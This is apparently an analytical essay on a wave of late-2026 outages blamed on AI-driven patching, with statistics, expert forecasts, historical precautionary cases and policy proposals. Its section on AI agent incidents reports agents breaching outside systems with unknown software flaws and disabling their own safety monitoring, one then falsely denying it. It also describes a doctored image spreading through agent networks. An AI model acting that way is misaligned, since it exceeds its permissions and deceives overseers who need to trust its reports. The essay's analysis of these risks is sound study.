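The explanation that patching caused the outages began with an article in the Washington Sun. Three people familiar with private talks told the newspaper that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc reports that the repairs had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, then told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. Hochstein thought the reporting made the link to patching explicit only for the NSA.

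The evidence about banks became stronger on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time patching against AI threats was causing the recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank, and a named source is better than three anonymous ones. But this explanation is also less embarrassing for a bank, because it attributes the outages to diligence about security. His statement also does not establish what happened at JPMorgan, though both banks' accounts could be right if a patch introduced JPMorgan's bug.

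Officials seemed to contradict themselves about whether the outages were connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before. The next day, he told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw "zero evidence" of a connection, according to Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*, but he also said that patching was causing short-term disruption. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a third official, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who blamed new technology running on very old computers.

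These statements are consistent if "related" means that one outage led to another or that one attacker planned them all. Separate outages in the same week can still share a cause if the organisations were all reacting to the same surge of newly found flaws.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, call the outages the first true wave of unintended consequences from increasingly powerful AI. So far the evidence supports this for the NSA and at least one bank. In the same column, however, they attribute the ground stop to old equipment, and on present evidence the two outages with the most detailed explanations, at Microsoft and the FAA, were unrelated to AI.

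### Whether nine outages in six days could be chance

Unrelated events bunch together more often than most people expect. If outages happen independently at an average of m in every six days, the chance of exactly k in a given six days is:

mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

Suppose, as an illustration, that m is 2. The probability of seven or more outages in one particular six-day window is then about 0.45%. However, nobody picked this window in advance, and the chance that at least one of the 61 separate six-day windows in a year has seven or more outages is about 24%. The cluster is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than it would be if the window had been chosen beforehand. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the average and on which outages count.

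| Assumed average per six days | Seven or more in one given window | Seven or more in at least one of 61 windows | Nine or more in at least one of 61 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 88% | 21% |

Chance is a poor explanation if the average is one outage per six days, but with an average of three, most years would have a six-day window with seven or more outages, and about one year in five would have a window with nine or more. Nobody has published the true average for outages of this size, so the calculation cannot show whether chance is the explanation. The Uptime Institute's 122 publicly reported data-centre outages in 2025 average about two per six days, but they come from the whole world and include many that few people heard about. The average for outages that make national news in the United States is probably lower.

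Two other considerations make chance more plausible than the table suggests. A run of outages can start on any day, not only at the beginning of one of 61 fixed windows, so it has more opportunities to occur. Also, after email and air travel had both failed, editors had more reason to cover a short outage at one airline or a hotel group, which they might have ignored in September.

*‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports 6.4 million American complaints that week on Downdetector, a website where people report outages. But the site's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of failures, because one email outage can produce more complaints than a hundred small outages.

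The time of month and year may also have contributed. Microsoft releases security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. In November that was the 10th, two days before the first of the nine outages. Many retailers and banks stop changing their systems before the late-November shopping season, so their engineers have a reason to finish changes in the weeks before. If patching is to blame, outages should be more common in the week after each second Tuesday than in other weeks, and the difference should have grown in 2026 along with the number of patches. Someone with a good list of outage dates could check this.

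### Incidents with AI agents

People write most hurried patches, but in other cases an AI agent did the damage itself. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June.

In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The owner of a breached system may see nothing wrong because the system keeps running, whereas people noticed the CrowdStrike failure within minutes.

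In another incident, agents caused security breaches at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes how they used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security while pursuing their goals. An employee who did this to finish a piece of work would seem unreasonable to colleagues. Hochstein argues that people cannot predict agents the way they learn to predict colleagues.

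On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfactory explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Whether these incidents count as interactions depends on how strictly the word is defined. It seems more useful to treat the breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face as faults in one system that reached others through a link. Two failures did combine in the Medicare case, since an agent can breach a portal only if the portal has a weakness, but by that standard every burglary through an open window is an interaction. Connection still mattered a great deal, because an agent with no access to outside networks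 could not have carried out either breach.

The monitoring cases are closer to true interactions. A misread instruction or a weakened monitor is a small problem on its own, but here the same misreading caused both failures at once. In Perrow's example of the space shuttle's two rubber seals, the failure of the main seal likewise disabled its backup. None of these incidents involved a clash between agents with different owners, which several of the experiments with shared budgets and servers tested.

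Hochstein expects another kind of failure as companies let agents repair their systems. Some engineers want an agent to respond first when something breaks, and to call a person only when it cannot fix the problem. This will probably work in many cases, but Hochstein worries about complicated failures in which the agent tries several repairs, makes things worse and only then calls someone. That person has to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and might even have to work against the agent while it keeps attempting repairs.

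Microsoft's outage shows that much simpler automation can already do this. The traffic management system spread the failure by working as designed. An agent might have recognised the pattern sooner than the engineers did, or it might have kept restarting servers into the same flood of traffic. Nobody has reported an agent making any of the nine November outages worse.

### Incident counts set against growth in use

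Calculating an incident rate from the 19 cases would require the number of tasks that OpenAI's agents carried out, which is probably in the millions. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish. The cases may be concentrated in May and June because the agents improved after June, because OpenAI investigated those months more thoroughly, or because later cases have not yet been published.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors compile mostly from news reports, covers a longer period. The 2025 and 2026 editions of Stanford University's *AI Index Report* give its yearly totals. The next table compares these totals with the number of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI announced towards the end of each year.

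| | Incidents recorded | ChatGPT's weekly users | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 100 million | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 233 | 300 million | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 362 | 800 million | 0.5 |

The number of incidents more than doubled in two years while the rate per user fell by about two-thirds. The invented payment network showed the same pattern, with the number rising as the rate fell. Neither trend is very reliable. The database covers all kinds of AI, including driverless cars and faked videos, so the number of ChatGPT users is only a rough measure of how much people use AI. The database's editors depend on journalists, who write about new kinds of harm more readily than about further examples of familiar ones. People who give an agent hours of work also use AI far more than people who ask a chatbot one question, so incidents per hour of use may have fallen faster than incidents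 per user.

The table also cannot show whether interactions have become more common. Many of the recorded incidents are deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, in which the technology worked as the criminal intended. A database that recorded whether each harm occurred only because two or more systems went wrong would be more useful for answering that question than a larger one.

### Whether the extra repairs will pay off

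The AI tools that cause the rush to repair software also help remove flaws that had been there for years. Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser who now works for an investment firm, told Reuters that AI helps companies find ten times as many flaws and is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. Security companies and their investors benefit when people believe this, but the PHP repair is consistent with it, because researchers found those flaws before any known attack.

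The danger that justifies hurried repairs is also real. VandeHei and Allen report that hackers have broken into supermarket refrigerators across Europe and spoiled millions of dollars' worth of food. They also report Google's announcement that it had, for the first time, identified attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched attacks without human involvement.

A company that skips tests may therefore be making a sensible choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a full test takes a week, that 2% of untested patches cause an outage compared with 0.5% of tested ones, and that a breach costs 100 times as much as an outage. Skipping the test adds 1.5 outages per 100 patches. Waiting for the test does more damage than skipping it if the chance of a breach through the flaw during that week is above 1.5 in 10,000. The chance could easily be higher for a flaw that attackers are already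 using, but it is probably lower for most of the 100,000. This supports Bressers's advice to work out which flaws need attention first. Some increase in outages could also result from faster patching that prevents breaches, though only the outages would make the news.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that the discovery and patching of flaws should rise to a peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. He compared the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Whether he is right depends mainly on how quickly people add new flaws. Suppose existing software contains 100,000 flaws and AI finds half of those remaining each year.

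| New flaws added each year | Found in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 55,000 | 32,500 | 21,000 | 16,000 |
| 50,000 | 75,000 | 62,500 | 56,000 | 53,000 |

In the first row, the rush is largely over within four years. In the second, it hardly eases, because discoveries cannot stay below the number of flaws that new code adds. Companies now use AI to write much more code, which makes the second row more likely, although they can also use it to check that code before release. Better models may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so that each new model starts another round of patches for software that seemed clean.

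## What experts expect of more capable AI, and how earlier warnings fared

Forecasts about advanced AI in connected systems rest mostly on argument, because people have little experience with large networks of AI agents. Researchers who expect more harmful interactions usually start from how AI differs from earlier technology, while those who disagree tend to start from how slowly people adopted earlier technology. Past warnings about chemicals, medicines and machines give some idea of how much to trust these forecasts.

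### Many agents in one network

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors which do little harm in one AI agent may compound across many, and that developers who test agents one at a time will not notice. They base this on three properties of agents. Agents are easy to copy, so networks of them can be much larger than networks of people. They act faster than people, which leaves less time to stop a failure. They are also more general than earlier software, so each one can affect many others. A trading program deals only with markets, but an agent can use email, databases and payment systems. These networks will probably grow, because companies that let agents act alone will have an advantage over those that wait for a person's approval.

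They classify failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as the sepsis teams did. Agents with different goals may conflict, as those sharing a computing budget did. Agents that should compete may collude, like the price-setting programs.

To show how errors build up, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as humorous or suitable for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article using only the new version. It got about 96% right at first but under 60% after the eighth rewrite. If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so a test of a single rewrite would have looked reassuring. The experiment probably overstates the problem for current models, which make fewer mistakes. A humorous version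 may also leave out details on purpose.

Attacks can also spread through a network. In 2024 Xiangming Gu and colleagues showed that one doctored image could take over a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles at each step, it takes twenty steps to reach a million agents and thirty to reach a billion.

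This is a good reason to test networks as well as single agents, but a weaker basis for predicting how often failures will happen. In the mathematical models of ecosystems, stability depended on whether links magnified or corrected a disturbance. Agents can pass on errors, but they can also check one another's work and pass on corrections just as fast. Nobody has measured which happens more often in networks that people use.

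### Accumulating harm and gradual loss of influence

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how smaller harms from AI could build up into a catastrophe. Many writers on catastrophic risk from AI instead imagine one decisive event, such as a very capable system seizing control. AI already contributes to fraud, false news, surveillance and job losses, which can weaken markets, governments and people's trust in one another. Because these all depend on each other, a modest shock could set off a cascade once enough damage has built up, and civilisation might not recover. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should not study existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects) as if they were unrelated to social harms.

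This argument holds only if people repair damage too slowly. In an invented example, if AI adds 10 units of damage a year and people repair a fifth of the existing damage each year, the damage levels off at 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units. If people repair only a tenth, it levels off at 100. Society collapses only if its breaking point is below the level where damage settles. Kasirzadeh leaves finding such thresholds to other work, so the argument describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing how near it is.

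In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They reason that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over these roles. Competition pushes each institution to rely on AI instead of people even if its leaders would prefer not to, and institutions that do so put pressure on the others.

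The paper reviews earlier versions of the idea. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger urged researchers to consider "the numerous potential side effects of many AI systems interacting". Critch and Stuart Russell later described a scenario in which companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without people.

If this happened, it would be an interaction in the strict sense. Workers replaced by one company can look for jobs elsewhere, but not if every company is replacing its staff, so the total harm would be larger than the sum of the harms each company would cause alone. Records of disasters and outages would not include it, because it would be a slow change in conditions rather than an event.

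*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both arguments for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human institutions weaken. That is a lot to assume, because chip factories and data centres need reliable electricity, enforceable contracts and customers with money. A society in serious decline might therefore stop improving its AI. Critch and Russell's scenario avoids this problem only if the automated industries can supply everything they need.

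### A few models behind many services

Hammond and colleagues also warn that many AI agents could fail together from a common cause. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents will probably run on a small number of models. A flaw in one of these could affect a hospital, a bank and a shipping company on the same day. Models from different companies may also share flaws because their training data overlap. They note, however, that some newer developers have built competitive models at lower cost.

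Of the four arguments, this one has the best support from past failures. The CrowdStrike update showed how much harm one widely used product can do in about an hour. The argument is also the easiest to check, because a regulator could count the important services that depend on each model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of the evidence. It drew on over 100 experts, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisers. According to a summary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, it divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" has a wider meaning there than "interacting". The summary's example is labour market disruption, which could be severe even if every AI system worked as intended.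 The first edition (January 2025) came closer to the common-cause argument, with a section on market concentration and single points of failure.

### The case that people will have time to adapt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they argue that AI affects most people only through organisations, which change slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials. In their view, such bottlenecks will affect the pace of change more than the models' abilities will.

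Narayanan and Kapoor set out the historical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence against the essay.

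Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. But they want to remove some bottlenecks. They would like faster drug testing, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. These changes would remove some of the delays that give people time to notice side effects, which is why Kapoor and colleagues also want much more investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

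Others expect AI itself to prevent many failures. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he expects AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. The AI agents that outperformed students in the beer game also give this view some support.

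In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2024) thinks people have handled the problems that technology creates surprisingly well, but doubts that this will last if AI far beyond human ability makes new problems appear faster. The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar worry in 1955. He thought that people used to absorb rapid change by spreading into new areas, but could no longer do so once the effects of technology covered the whole Earth.

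### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides can agree that models will improve quickly and still disagree about how fast organisations will adopt them. Slow adoption protects people only if it is slow everywhere. In the wave of patching in 2026, researchers used AI to find flaws very quickly, while banks still needed time to test each repair, and this difference in speed seems to have caused some of the trouble. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about hospitals, where trials and licensing slow adoption, but their argument is weaker for software that anyone can download and use that day.

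The two sides also differ on whether people will be able to undo mistakes. A company can withdraw a faulty update, but it can't recall a model it has let the public download. A firm that replaced its staff with agents could switch the agents off, but by then it might have nobody who remembers how to do the work. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group worry about damage to the institutions that normally correct mistakes, while Kapoor's group thinks reform can keep them working.

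It is also unclear whether oversight can grow with use. If ten people can each check 100 of an agent's actions a day, they can check all of 1,000 daily actions but only 1% of 100,000. AI checkers could keep up, and they may catch many routine errors more reliably than tired people do. But a checker built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots, which more checking would not remove.

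### Warnings that people ignored

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen case studies of hazards such as asbestos and CFCs. The editors asked the contributors four questions. The first two, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, were when scientists gave the first credible warning and what regulators then did or failed to do. Asbestos is one of the worst cases. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported its harm to workers' health in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

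The agency published a second, much longer volume in 2013. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, five of its stories show the benefits of acting quickly on a warning. The summary also includes the agency's version of the claim about connection, which is that risks may spread faster than society can recognise and respond to them because people now take up technologies faster and in more countries at once. The case histories are weak evidence for this, since many describe slow responses to products that spread decades ago.

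All the cases in the 2001 volume were "false negatives", in which nobody acted on a warning in time. The editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, in which officials took precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged this gap and gave it as one reason for the second volume.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

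In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few authors, including Aaron Wildavsky, who favoured trial and error over precaution. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist.

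Only four of the 88 met this test. Hansen and Tickner judged about a third to be real risks, including acid rain, which critics had dismissed but which damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. They considered another third unresolved, including whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution had created a new risk.

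Nitrites in cured meat involve such a trade-off. They prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. In 1978 American officials required producers to use less nitrite rather than none, and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The amount left in meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism, and these measures apparently did not require a further fix.

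The four confirmed false alarms were about saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a new strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Experts had good reasons to worry, because every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of whom died or suffered serious side effects, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long.

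### What the counts leave out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but the figures don't establish this. Four of the 88 alleged false alarms met a strict definition, which doesn't show how many of all warnings were wrong. Measuring that would require a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. The agency's editors, like most people who collect such case histories, chose theirs afterwards.

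The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because it excludes unresolved cases and mistaken warnings that led to no regulation. It therefore leaves out the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Regulators never acted on that claim, but many British parents did, and vaccination rates fell. In 2013, the year of the review, a measles outbreak around Swansea in Wales led to about 1,200 reported cases. Two of the four confirmed false alarms, the maize disease and swine flu, were not about the side effects of a technology.

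The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to precaution on companies protecting short-term profits and on scientists who demand very strong evidence. This may explain some of the opposition, but it does not answer the objection that the cases are a selected group. In a study published in 2005, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared how cautious European and American regulators were by listing nearly 3,000 risks that people had raised and drawing 100 at random. A similar sample of old warnings, followed up to see which came true, would be more useful than the examples either side chooses.

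Even then, some warnings would be hard to score. Before 2000, engineers warned that programs that stored years as two digits would fail together at the new year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But much of their software came from suppliers who had already repaired it. Nielsen points out that warnings about AI can also be self-defeating predictions of the kind Merton described.

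The historical record therefore provides no percentage to apply to warnings about AI. It shows that officials have ignored well-founded warnings for decades, and that a reasonable precaution can kill people. It makes sense to judge each measure by the mechanism it is meant to stop and by the harm and expense it would cause if the danger turned out to be small.

### Waiting periods and staged release

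When new technologies arrive faster than people learn about the previous ones, people face several poorly understood technologies at once. Waiting between models is meant to reduce this overlap. Amodei wants a law requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The main aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

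Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security research. Parekh reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how long a wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They estimated about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this estimate, a 60-day wait would provide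 only about a third of a year, though a 90-day wait or an extension by the agency would presumably provide more. The estimate depends on a model of events that have never happened, but the reason for the short delay is convincing.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies to such critics that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead if China did not slow down too.

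Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under a plan from the company leading that competition. The November plan gives the government more power than this criticism suggests, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

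The proposed wait would do little directly about harmful interactions in everyday use, because it restricts research with a new model, and most interactions appear only when customers connect the model to other systems. Staged release, in which a small group gets the model first, addresses these interactions more directly. But it can miss faults that appear only under heavy load, as it did at Microsoft. That defect caused no trouble for more than three months, so a 90-day trial would have missed it too.

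### Using different models

Hammond and colleagues suggest building agents on a wider variety of models, to reduce the danger of many failing from the same cause. How much this helps depends on how organisations use the variety. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations depend on such models, and that each model is unavailable on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| | Days on which any organisation stops | Organisations stopped on such a day | Average stopped per day |
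|---|---|---|---|
| All use one model | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ten models, each used by 100 organisations | 9.6% | Usually 100 | 10 |
| Every organisation needs all ten models | 9.6% | 1,000 | 96 |
| Every organisation can switch between two models | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Dividing the organisations among ten models leaves the average harm unchanged. Failures become almost ten times as frequent but usually a tenth as large. A government worried about the worst case should prefer this. A service that needs many models at once is worse off than one that needs a single model. Being able to switch between two models helps most, but only if they rarely fail together. If a shared flaw disabled both on 0.1% of days, the average in the last row would rise about elevenfold, to 1.1.

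Keeping a second model ready costs money because engineers have to test every change with both. Variety also creates more pairs of systems that may misread each other's data, as the seven open-source programs did. If one model is much safer than the others, moving customers to less safe ones for variety could do more harm than good.

### Separating systems

Cascades spread through connections, so companies can limit them by restricting what each agent can reach. If a million agents are split evenly into 1,000 sealed groups, a malicious image that enters one group can infect at most 1,000 agents.

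Separating agents from other systems removes much of what makes them useful. An AI travel agent that cannot contact airlines, for example, is not much help. Separation can also make small failures worse, as it did for the banks in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and it can block the kind of help Spain received when it used power from its neighbours to restart its grid. A link that people can cut quickly and restore later may be better than no link, provided they have tested the switch under the conditions in which they would need it.

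### Incident reports and spare capacity

To tell whether agents are becoming safer, we need to know both how often they fail and how much work they do. The *International AI Safety Report* includes incident reporting among useful practices, according to IISD, a research institute. Amodei would require companies to disclose serious incidents and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Those evaluators could also collect missing figures on agents' activity, such as the hours they worked and the number of outside systems they could change.

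In aviation, for example, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional ones. In June 2026 Amodei recommended aviation-style testing of AI models before release. But testing each model alone would miss failures between agents from different companies, so Hammond and colleagues want several tested together.

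Companies may object that usage figures reveal commercial secrets. Compulsory reporting would also make incidents appear to surge in the first year, and a regulator could receive more reports than it can read. American nuclear regulators had that problem before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Organisations can build the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend without knowing which forecast is right. A hospital that can work from paper records for a day is better prepared for a faulty update, an attack or a power cut. But staff have to practise, and spare equipment earns nothing on ordinary days, so a company will be tempted to go without it if its competitors do. Resilience also offers little protection against the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit's group describes, because services might keep running normally while it happens.
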